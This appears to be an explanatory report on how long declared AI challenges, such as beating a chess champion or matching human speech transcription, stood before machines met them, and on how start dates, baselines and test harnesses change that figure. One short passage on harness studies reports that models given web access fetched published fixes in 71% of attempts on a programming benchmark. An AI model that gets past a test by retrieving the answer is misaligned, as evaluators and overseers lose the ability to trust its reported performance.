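# How long declared AI challenges stood before machines met them

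## What a declared challenge is and how to time it

A *declared challenge* is a task that someone has publicly named as a goal or barrier for machines, with a bar against which others can check a result. Its *standing time* is the time from the declaration to the first machine result that meets the bar. Since the early days of computing, researchers, sponsors and sceptics have declared challenges that machines could not yet meet. Many were games, such as chess, Go and poker. Others were everyday human skills, such as transcribing a telephone call or answering questions about a paragraph, and recent ones include expert examinations and contest mathematics.

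The time a challenge stood is the date a machine met it minus the date it was declared. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the two dates, and defensible choices can change the answer by a factor of eight.

A goal is a challenge rather than a wish only if it sets a bar for success. *Criteria of maturity for a Grand Challenge*, from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, includes the condition that everyone can see how far, and when, researchers have met the goal. In *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence*, Selman, Brooks and colleagues (1996) tried to write such goals for their own field. Bart Selman, who chaired the panel, wanted concrete problems with a good chance of being solved within five to ten years, and used the defeat of the world chess champion as his model. Some of the replies show how hard it is to write such goals. Rodney Brooks asked for a program that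 plays chess the way a human does, and for a speech system built on "very different principles" from those then in use. Both are reasonable research aims, but nobody could say on what day a program achieved either.

A challenge does not have to be useful, though. The robot football competition RoboCup acknowledges that a football-playing robot will have little social or economic effect by itself, and calls its goal a "landmark project" for that reason.

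### When the clock starts

The *start date* is the date of the event from which standing time is measured. That event might be a paper that suggests the idea, a prize, a bet, the release of a dataset, or the first serious program. For a single challenge, these events can be decades apart. In 1950, Alan Turing described his imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. The first contest for a prize based on it took place in 1991.

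Medical statisticians have the same problem when they time relapses and deaths. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) notes that a cancer patient's survival time may run from diagnosis or from complete remission, so a study has to state which. Columbia Public Health's *Time-To-Event Data Analysis* lists four things to define before analysis begins: the target event, the time origin, the time scale and how participants leave the study.

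Timing an AI challenge from an early date includes all the years when computers were too slow for anyone to try, while timing it from a later one, such as a dataset release, measures only how long a particular test held up against people already working on it. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things, so an average that mixes them is not a useful measure of either.

### Whom the machine has to match

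A challenge can set the bar at the level of an average person, an expert or a champion. The *human baseline* is the measured human score, or the named human opponent, that a machine must match. In chess it was a named opponent, but for a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems), someone has to test people to get a score.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demanding way to set the human baseline: give a demographically representative sample of adults, with at least an upper secondary education, the same tasks, instructions and access to tools as the machine. Practice has been looser. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the baselines of SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. For six of the ten, the organisers based the human score on the majority vote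 of five crowdworkers on 100 items per test, while the machines answered every item. On one test, those 100 items were 3% of the total. Workers on another earned $3.60 an hour, which Declerck and colleagues suspect helped to widen the machines' lead. Careless or badly paid people set a low baseline, which machines meet sooner, so the challenge stands for less time. Majority voting probably lengthens that time, since five people voting together tend to make fewer mistakes than one.

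Organisers can also change a challenge's terms after it has been declared. Turing forecast that by 2000 an average interrogator would correctly identify the computer no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of conversation. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize contest, held in November 1991. The prize committee thought no program had the slightest chance of passing Turing's original test, so it limited each conversation to a single topic and forbade the judges any "trickery or guile". After equipment failures, the organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

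Five of the ten judges then took the winning program, whose declared topic was "whimsical conversation", for a human. This result should not count as meeting Turing's forecast, even though it beat his number nine years early, because the committee had in effect set a new and much easier challenge under the old name. Shieber, a referee at the event, reported that computer experts could readily tell the programs from the people, and that many of the programs' tricks dated from ELIZA, a chatbot from 1965.

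### What counts as meeting the bar

If the challenge is to be better than the world champion, one match might settle it, or it might take a long series. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman chess nine years later, to 2006, because winning a match does not prove a higher playing strength. In 2006, a program's rating of 2902 passed the best human rating of the day, Kasparov's 2851.

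Scores on repeated attempts leave similar room for interpretation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the chance that a system succeeds at least once in several tries from the chance that it succeeds every time. A system that solves a task on 75% of attempts will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, but on all three only about 42% of the time. Whether it meets a 90% bar depends on which measure the rules use.

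A stricter standard is whether a result holds up against people trying to break it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to defeat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, by steering it into blind spots, though they were not strong Go players themselves. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a different kind of exploit that won 91% of games against a later KataGo running at superhuman strength. These results do not reopen the challenge of beating the best human at Go, because standing time is defined to end at the first result that meets the declared bar, and no one had declared that the program must be unexploitable. A challenge with that requirement would be timed separately, from the date someone declared it.

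Benchmarks have an ending of their own that people often confuse with human level. *Saturation* is the state in which the best systems score near a benchmark's ceiling and nobody can tell them apart any longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, point out that systems can reach the human score while still differing clearly from one another, in which case the test goes on being useful. They measure saturation with an index,

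S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. To keep huge tests from dominating, they count a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*. On a test of 10,000 items, a leader at 90% and a fifth system at 88% give an index of about 0.8, which they class as high. With the fifth system at 80%, the index drops to about 0.02.

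Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined had saturated. Their saturation index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five systems are stuck together at 30% also looks saturated. They call this stagnation, and a new method can end it. Saturation is therefore a poor end date for a challenge whose bar was human performance.

The last complication, a recent one, is that a model's score can depend on the software around it during a test. This software, called a *harness*, controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. It matters because many current tests are for agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps with tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in a standardised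 harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. If a challenge had set the bar at 50%, the model would have met it only in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models.

That conclusion looks too strong given the results in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). Liu and Han ran seven models through three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same setup. Some pairings of harness and model showed large effects. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 with another. So a pass by two or three points may be luck, and a harness that suits a model unusually well can bring an end date forward.

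What the harness lets a model do can matter more than how well the harness is built. Liu and Han found that, in early runs with web access, two families of models fetched the published fix from the internet in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

### One history, three lengths

An invented case shows how much the measured time depends on these choices. In 1980 an essayist writes that no machine will ever name birds by their song as reliably as the country's best birdwatcher. A student writes the first serious program in 1988. In 1995 a club offers a prize for a program that does as well as an average walker, and in 2005 a university releases a benchmark of recordings with the average walker's score as its baseline. In 2010 a program reaches that score and wins the club's prize. In 2014 another program beats the national champion in a single afternoon.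 In 2020 a third wins a series of a hundred rounds against the same champion, and the series includes recordings that the champion's friends picked to fool it.

| Clock starts with | Average walker's score (2010) | One match with the champion (2014) | Long series with the champion (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay (1980) | 30 years | 34 years | 40 years |
| First program (1988) | 22 years | 26 years | 32 years |
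| Prize (1995) | 15 years | 19 years | 25 years |
| Benchmark (2005) | 5 years | 9 years | 15 years |

For the same bird challenge, a writer can truthfully report 40 years to show that AI is slow or 5 years to show that it is fast. Timing the challenge by its prize gives 15 years.

A start date and a bar should come from the same declaration, so some cells are easier to defend than others. The benchmark's bar was an average walker, so 5 years is right for that challenge. The essayist asked for the best birdwatcher in the country, which gives 34 or 40 years, depending on whether one afternoon is enough. The 30-year figure matches no challenge that anyone set, because it combines the essayist's date with the club's much lower bar.

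### Challenges that are still open

A *censored case* is a challenge that is still open at the time of data collection, so we know only its minimum standing time. If a challenge dates from 2000 and no machine has met it by 2026, its standing time is at least 26 years. Recording it as exactly 26 years or leaving it out would be wrong.

Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured the error caused by leaving out unfinished cases. They simulated 1,000 cases with a true median time of 25, where observation ended too early for about 31% of cases on average. Dropping the unfinished cases gave a median of about 22. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed, gave 25.1. The error was larger among the slow cases because long waits are the most likely to be unfinished when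 the data close. Dropping unfinished cases lowered the time by which three-quarters of events had happened from 35.4 to 30.4. The same mechanism causes truncation bias, which makes recent challenges look quicker than they are.

An abandoned challenge stays in the count as an open one, as long as a machine could still meet its bar. The undated list from BCS marks a championship chess program as completed, the Turing test as "inactive", Russian-to-English translation as "failed", and a Go program of professional standard as "too difficult". Machines later reached professional standard at Go, so dropping that challenge would have removed one of the longest waits from the record.

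### A different clock: crossing the human range

The best-known measurements in this area time how long machines took to go from beginner level to the top human level at each task, rather than how long a declared challenge stood. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made them to test some writers' claim that the distance from a dull person to a genius is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so machines should cross it quickly. The group sets out this argument and its doubts about it in *The range of human intelligence*.

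For chess, AI Impacts counts 49 years, from 1957, when a program played at about the strength of a human beginner, to 2006, though it warns that its sources for the early ratings are poor. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years for that video game, ending at high professional level. Image recognition is the outlier at three years, from 2012 to 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), which uses a well-known test of sorting photographs into categories.

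The image figure is based on very few people. Five volunteers, with a median accuracy of 81%, represent beginners, and a single practised annotator, with a 5.1% error rate, represents experts. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* defined beginner level as roughly twice the human error rate and superhuman level as half of it, which gave different dates for the same contest, 2013 to 2017. It could not find a beginner date for one form of poker, because programs had played almost exclusively against professionals and each other.

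A crossing time takes no account of when a challenge was declared or how long machines spent below beginner level. AI Impacts puts that earlier period at more than 14 years for image recognition, against three for the crossing itself. A challenge can therefore stand for decades even if machines meet it within a few years of reaching beginner level. The 49 years for chess and the three for images are crossing times, so they do not belong in a table of standing times. For each case from chess onward, this report gives the start date, the bar and the event taken as the end.

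## Chess, 1950 to 1997

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match at normal tournament speed. If the challenge was to beat the champion in a match, Deep Blue met it then. The challenge has four plausible starting dates, ranging from 1950 to 1980, so it stood for between 17 and 47 years, depending on which date is used.

### Four start dates

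The earliest challenge dates from March 1950, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He chose chess because its rules and goal are sharply defined, and because people generally think that playing it well takes thought. A machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow their definition of thinking. Shannon wanted "a skilful game, perhaps comparable to that of a good human player", rather than a program that could beat the world champion.

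On 14 November 1957, at the banquet of an operations research conference in Pittsburgh, Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He was presenting a paper he had written with Allen Newell. His evidence, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints, included one computer that played a fair game of checkers and several that knew the rudiments of chess. The talk appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

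In 1968 David Levy, then Scottish champion, bet the AI researcher John McCarthy £500 that no program would beat Levy in a match within ten years. Levy and Newborn recount in *The Levy Bet* (1982) that their host that evening, Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Peterson (1997) reported that Deep Blue's builders received the prize.

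| Start | Bar set at the time | Time to Deep Blue's win | First machine to meet that bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's paper, 1950 | A good human player | 47 years | MacHack-6 in 1966 or Belle in 1983 |
| Simon and Newell's forecast, 1957 | The world champion | 39½ years | Deep Blue in 1997 |
| Levy's bet, 1968 | Levy himself | 29 years | Deep Thought in 1989 |
| Fredkin Prize, 1980 | The reigning champion | 17 years | Deep Blue in 1997 |

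The best single figure for chess is 39½ years, because Simon and Newell named the standard that Deep Blue met. The popular figure of 47 years counts from Shannon in 1950, but he never set that standard. His own standard was "good" play, which took 16 years if "good" means an average tournament player, the level that MacHack-6, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached in 1966, and 33 years if it means a master. Levy's challenge stood for 21 years, until Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, beat him 4–0 in 1989, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

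AI Impacts gives a crossing time of 49 years, ending in 2006. Another of its pages, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates superhuman chess to the 1997 match, which would shorten the crossing time to 40 years.

### How the machines chose a move

Shannon's plan begins with an *evaluation function*, a formula that turns a position into a number. His example, which he offered only as an illustration, can be written as

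f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. The first six letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights (N) and pawns. The king counts for 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses. M is the number of legal moves a side has. If White has won a knight for a pawn and has five more legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 1 + 0.5, or +2.5.

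A score is a poor guide to what happens next, so the program also looks ahead. *Minimax* search assumes that White will pick the move with the highest score and Black the reply with the lowest. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. Black's best replies hold White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. A deeper search repeats the procedure, working backwards from the furthest positions to the present one.

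No machine can search every continuation to the end of a chess game. Assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side, Shannon estimated that there were 10^120 possible continuations. Even looking ahead three moves by each side produces about a billion positions. At a million positions per second, which he thought very optimistic for the time, a machine would need over 16 minutes to choose a single move.

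*Alpha-beta pruning* removes most of that work without changing the answer. In the same example, the program has found that White's first move guarantees +1. The first reply it tries to the second move scores −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or worse. The second move therefore cannot beat the first, and the program skips the other two replies. If the first reply to the third move also rules that move out, the program scores five positions instead of nine. The saving depends on trying strong replies early. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, Newell and Simon, McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno arrived at the idea independently.

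Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces the number of positions a chess program has to search. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) write in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that each extra *ply*, a move by one side, multiplies that number by about 38 without pruning but by only about six with it. An eight-ply search would then cover about four trillion positions without pruning and 1.7 million with it. At 750,000 positions per second, Deep Thought would need 67 days for the first search and a little over two seconds for the second.

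A search that stops at a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange. The program then counts a captured knight as a gain, even though the opponent can recapture on the next move. Shannon saw this problem and suggested following captures and checks until the position was quiet. Nearly all later programs did this in some form.

### From beginner to champion

Shannon also wanted the machine to discard pointless moves early, as people do. He cited an experiment by Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, describe a field divided between people who wanted programs to reason as human players do and people who wanted whatever worked on a computer. The second group became dominant in the 1970s, when programmers noticed that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points.

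Those are points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in their games. Masters start at about 2200 and grandmasters, who hold the highest title, at 2500. Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800.

| Year | Machine | Rating | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800, poorly sourced | – |
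| 1966 | MacHack-6 | about 1500 | – |
| 1979 | Northwestern University's Chess 4.x | 2000 | – |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200 | – |
| 1988 | Hitech | 2400 | 120,000 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 | 750,000 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2700 to 2850, estimated | 200 million |

Much of the later speed came from chips built only for chess. Hitech used 64 of them, one for each square. In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a single chip that generated moves ten times faster than all 64 together. His team's first machine, ChipTest, used scrounged parts worth no more than $1,000. Its successor, Deep Thought, automatically tuned the 120 or so numbers in its evaluation function by comparing the moves it chose with those in 900 master games. It also searched further along lines where one side had only one good reply.

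Three of the team joined IBM and built Deep Blue. Hsu (1999) reports in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that the 1997 machine had 480 chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. By then he regarded speed as secondary. The designers focused on building chess knowledge into the chip, including evaluation terms for every computer weakness they knew of.

Deep Blue lost its first match with Kasparov, in 1996, by 2 points to 4. IBM's team upgraded it heavily and it won the rematch. Regan later used a strong modern chess program to judge the moves in both matches and converted their quality into ratings. Deep Blue rated 2915 in the first match and 2850 in the rematch, while Kasparov rated 2610 and 2585. The margins of error are around 200 points or more, and the method measures agreement with the judging program. The ratings therefore do not prove that Deep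 Blue was already the better player in 1996, but they do suggest that the difference between losing and winning was smaller than the two scores imply.

Much the same approach had already worked in checkers (English draughts). Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta, combined alpha-beta search with stored perfect play for endings. It took the world man–machine title in 1994, 37 years after Simon's remark about a computer that played a fair game. Unlike Deep Blue, Chinook won without beating the champion in a match, because Marion Tinsley withdrew through illness after six draws. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that checkers programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, somewhat less time than chess programs. This kind of search did not succeed in Go until AlphaGo added learned judgement of positions.

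### What people expected

The mathematician Richard Bellman promptly objected to the ten-year forecast in the same journal. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summarised his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Bellman was right that the chess forecast was incorrect. When the deadline passed in November 1967, the best program played at the level of an average tournament player. In a 1998 email, which appears in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon still called the set of four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is generous, since the chess forecast was off by nearly 30 years, although a machine did eventually do what he had predicted.

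In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted the whole approach, arguing that good players sense which part of the board matters before they start counting out moves, and that programs had nothing equivalent. MacHack beat him in 1967. His description of human players still looks sound, and de Groot's 44 positions support it. But it misled people about what a machine would need, because the challenge was to win, and a machine could do that by examining millions of positions that no person would bother with.

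Levy's scepticism held up better for a while. In 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". He won his bet in Toronto in 1978, beating Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. But he lost one game, and a year later he said he had no doubt that a computer would become champion, in an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*.

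Specialists remained divided for another decade. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a machine would ever beat the top player. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He said "No way," and ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. In a poll of experts and strong players at the 1989 computer championship in Edmonton, the median guess for when a machine would beat the world champion was about 2000. Hsu said 1994, Levy said 2014, and one respondent said never.

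Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, was first too optimistic about computer chess and then too pessimistic. In February 1989 the newspaper article *‘Deep Thought’ in chess* reported that he confidently predicted a machine stronger than Kasparov within three years. A year later he and his colleagues published experiments in which programs played against versions of themselves. They concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future.

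### Was the date predictable from the curve?

Hsu and colleagues used search speed to predict when a machine might beat Kasparov. Their next machine was to be a thousand times faster than Deep Thought. Each extra ply of search requires six times the speed, so the increase would add just under four plies. At 200 points a ply, that would raise the playing strength from about 2600 to about 3400, with a possible win over Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992". A French critic, Pierre Nolot, pointed out that a rating of 3400 implied a score of about 24 out of 25 against Kasparov, and he found it odd to speak only of a serious challenge. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated the objection for an online chess group, where Hsu answered that the number was just "simple minded extrapolation".

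Deep Blue arrived five years later than hoped and reached about a fifth of the planned speed. The extra speed also added less strength than the forecast assumed. Going from 750,000 to 200 million positions per second adds about three plies, which at 200 rating points per ply should have put Deep Blue near 3200, several hundred points above the estimates of its actual strength. The makers of Belle had already found diminishing returns beyond seven plies, as Regan notes, and the trend continued after Deep Blue. According to *the new chess world champion* (2014), people once credited each doubling of speed with 50 points and later with about 30, while the 200-point rule implies 77.

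Extending the ratings by year works better. For each date, this means drawing a straight line through the last two ratings in the table and extending it to 2800, roughly Kasparov's level. The 1966 line reaches 2800 in 1983, which is 14 years too early, and it relies on a doubtful figure for 1957. The 1979 line reaches it in 2000, the 1983 line in 1995, the 1988 line in 1998 and the 1990 line in 1993. From about 1979, this method could have come within about four years of the right date, while experts were still arguing about whether machines would ever reach that level. This is a rough exercise done with hindsight, and it mixes American and international ratings, which differ somewhat. It also requires a common scale for people and machines, which few other challenges have had.

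No one could tell from the curve who would pay for the machine. Without IBM's custom chips, the chess challenge would probably have stood for most of another decade. AI Impacts found that the best program's rating on ordinary home computers also rose in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to ten years of progress. That line started at a rating of 1631 and passed the best humans only around 2005, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. World champion Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with the commercial program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost to it in 2006.

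## Speech and image recognition, 1969 to 2017

In speech and image recognition, machines are compared with the human error rate on a fixed set of recordings or pictures, because there is no champion to beat. Microsoft and IBM each measured professional transcribers on the same phone calls and got different error rates, so the date of human-level transcription is either October 2016 or August 2017. In image recognition, machines beat the human error rate in 2015, but that rate comes almost entirely from one person.

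### Pierce's attack and the ARPA programme

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, attacked speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a retrospective named after the letter, summarises his case. Pierce thought general-purpose recognition was out of reach for the time being, and he called the research a deception and a waste of money. He argued that people hear very little of what others say and work out the rest from what they know. On a noisy train, a native speaker can follow an English conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A machine would therefore need something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years.

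Pierce was probably wrong about how people listen. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) describes an experiment in which people heard nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive" and missed only 2% of the randomly chosen words. A leading recogniser of the early 1990s, with a similar vocabulary and no grammar, got 17% wrong. The best machine error was 3.6% with a grammar that limited which words could follow which, so the machines needed context more than the people did.

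Pierce's letter set no measurable target, so nobody can say exactly when a machine proved him wrong. In 1971 a group of scientists under Allen Newell proposed a target that anyone could check, and the US defence research agency ARPA funded a five-year programme to meet it. Raj Reddy recounts in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. In September 1976 Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Harpy, which took spoken requests for documents. It knew 1,011 words, got the meaning wrong 5% of the time and ran about ten times faster than the target required.

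Harpy's builders compiled every sentence that its grammar allowed, with the possible pronunciations, into a single network. The program matched a recording against paths through this network, and at each step it kept only the best path and those nearly as good, a method called *beam search*. Much of Harpy's accuracy came from its restricted grammar. Hearsay-II, a sister system, got about 16% of sentences wrong with Harpy's grammar and 42% with a more complex one.

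The ARPA challenge therefore stood for five years, as planned. Reddy called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. Meeting the challenge did not refute Pierce, whose argument was about unrestricted speech.

### Switchboard and the counting of errors

Unrestricted speech had a separate test, Switchboard, a collection of about 2,400 phone calls in which American strangers discuss a set topic. According to *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Holliman, 1993), Texas Instruments recorded the calls in 1990 and 1991 with defence funding, and the first release followed in 1992–93.

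Researchers score transcripts by *word error rate*:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the machine substituted, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in a careful human transcript. If a caller says "I was at home on Friday night" and the machine writes "he was home on a Friday night", it has substituted "he" for "I", dropped "at" and added "a". That is three errors in seven words, an error rate of 43%. All errors count equally. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, point out that turning "I was at home" into "I was not at home" gives an error rate of 25%, the same as dropping the word "at".

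The first systems tried on Switchboard got about 67% of words wrong, Lippmann reports. By April 1995 the best system got 43% wrong, according to ISIP, a speech research institute at Mississippi State University, and in autumn 1997 the best of six teams still got 35% wrong on a newer set of calls. Progress stalled at around 15% in the mid-2000s, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017).

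These systems used *hidden Markov models*, which treat speech as a chain of states, roughly pieces of speech sounds, that the machine cannot observe directly. About every 10 milliseconds the recogniser measures the sound. An acoustic model estimates how likely each state is to produce those measurements, and a language model estimates how likely each word is after the few words before it. The recogniser then searches for the word sequence W that gives the largest value of

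P(sounds | W) × P(W).

"Two" and "too" have the same value for the first factor, so only the second can distinguish them. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, recall that linguists and AI experts doubted that such a simple model could represent language. But researchers could estimate its probabilities from data, and it improved as they gained more recordings, text and computing power.

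Deep neural networks ended the stall. In a 2017 review of AI trends, the blogger srconstantin dates the jump in speech recognition to 2011. Networks were first used to score sounds, and later also as the language model, where they could use everything said so far instead of the last few words. In September 2016, *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues) reported an error rate of 6.2% on the standard Switchboard test, a set of calls that the US standards agency NIST had used in 2000.

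### Which human error rate?

A month later, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), the same team announced that its system had matched people. To measure human performance, the team added the test calls to a commercial transcription vendor's weekly work without comment. One transcriber typed each call and a second corrected the transcript. They got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives. In the version of the paper revised in February 2017, the system's error rates were 5.8% and 11.0%. The difference on Switchboard was about 21 words in 21,400.

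IBM's researchers found a human error rate of 5.9% suspiciously high, because the field had long quoted 4%. The 4% figure appears in Lippmann's paper, but Microsoft's team traced it to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports IBM's own measurement of human error, made with a vendor that knew about the experiment. Three transcribers, picked for their past work, spent 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings on a first pass, and a fourth person checked the results. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's machine had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so Saon and colleagues concluded that no machine had yet matched humans. In August 2017 Microsoft's next system reached 5.1% on Switchboard.

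Both baselines are defensible, but IBM's favors the humans because it uses the transcriber who did best on the test. The three checked transcripts had an average error rate of 5.3% and the unchecked ones 5.7%, so IBM's machine had already beaten a typical professional's first pass. October 2016 is the right date for matching ordinary professional work, and August 2017 for matching the best that a careful team had managed. The choice of baseline moves the end date by only ten months, which hardly matters for a challenge that had stood for more than two decades. It matters far more on CallHome, where the machine did better than Microsoft's transcribers but was 3.5 points behind IBM's best.

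IBM's team also noticed that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings, which might have let the machine learn their voices. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, checked this for Microsoft's system. It had an error rate of 7.5% on the four new speakers and 5.9% on the others, but human transcribers showed a similar gap, with 7.7% and 6.0%. The four new speakers were apparently harder to understand, though four is a small sample. In an informal test at a conference, visitors tried to tell the human transcript from the machine's by its mistakes and were right 53% of the time, close to chance.

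The answer key is itself a human transcript, which is a deeper problem. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that conversational speech has no objective truth apart from human transcription. The first transcripts of the Switchboard collection had error rates above 10%, according to OpenSLR, an online archive of speech data. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues had a linguist correct the test's answer key, then rescored the machine and human transcripts. The error rate of the IBM research system that held the official record fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. This gave it a clear lead on these calls over the two best of four human transcription services, which scored 4.3% and 4.8%. The linguist could consult the human transcripts but not the machines', which if anything favoured the people.

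### What parity on Switchboard left out

The test has one American speaker on each line. Microsoft's 2016 system relied on this, and on CallHome it got 37.5% and 64.7% of words wrong for two people who shared a line with someone who talked more. Recognisers still have trouble identifying who is speaking, so Harrington and colleagues cut their 2026 recordings down to single speakers.

Speech recognisers also handle some accents poorly. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites a 2020 study of five commercial systems whose error rates averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. It also cites a test on Jamaican Patois in which the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser had an error rate of 89%. Further training on Patois reduced a smaller version's error rate to 30%, so a shortage of suitable recordings was a large part of the problem.

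Machines have gained most on noisy speech. Lippmann reports that in the mid-1990s, people got about 1% of words wrong in loud car noise, while a good recogniser got nearly 13% wrong. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 people got 85.6% of the words in noisy recordings right, while the two best recognisers got 94% and 95%. The listeners came from varied backgrounds and got nearly 5% of words wrong even on clean speech, so professionals might have done better.

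Current systems do very well on standard tests but perform unevenly on other speech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems on 12 datasets, and the top systems on the leaderboard averaged about 4.4% errors in late 2026. Harrington and colleagues put the best system's error rate at around 2% for read speech and 5–12% for spontaneous speech. They tested another advanced system on thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester and found that errors made up about 10% of the transcribed text. The system also supplied words for 83% of the passages the researchers found unintelligible. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) found that four leading systems with similar benchmark scores performed very differently on accented, noisy and impaired speech. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, by Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) at the voice company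 Hume AI, also found failures that clean-speech tests miss.

Harrington and colleagues had no separate human score for comparison, so their 10% does not show that a person would do better. Anyone declaring a broader speech challenge will first have to measure people on the same recordings.

### ImageNet and one man's score

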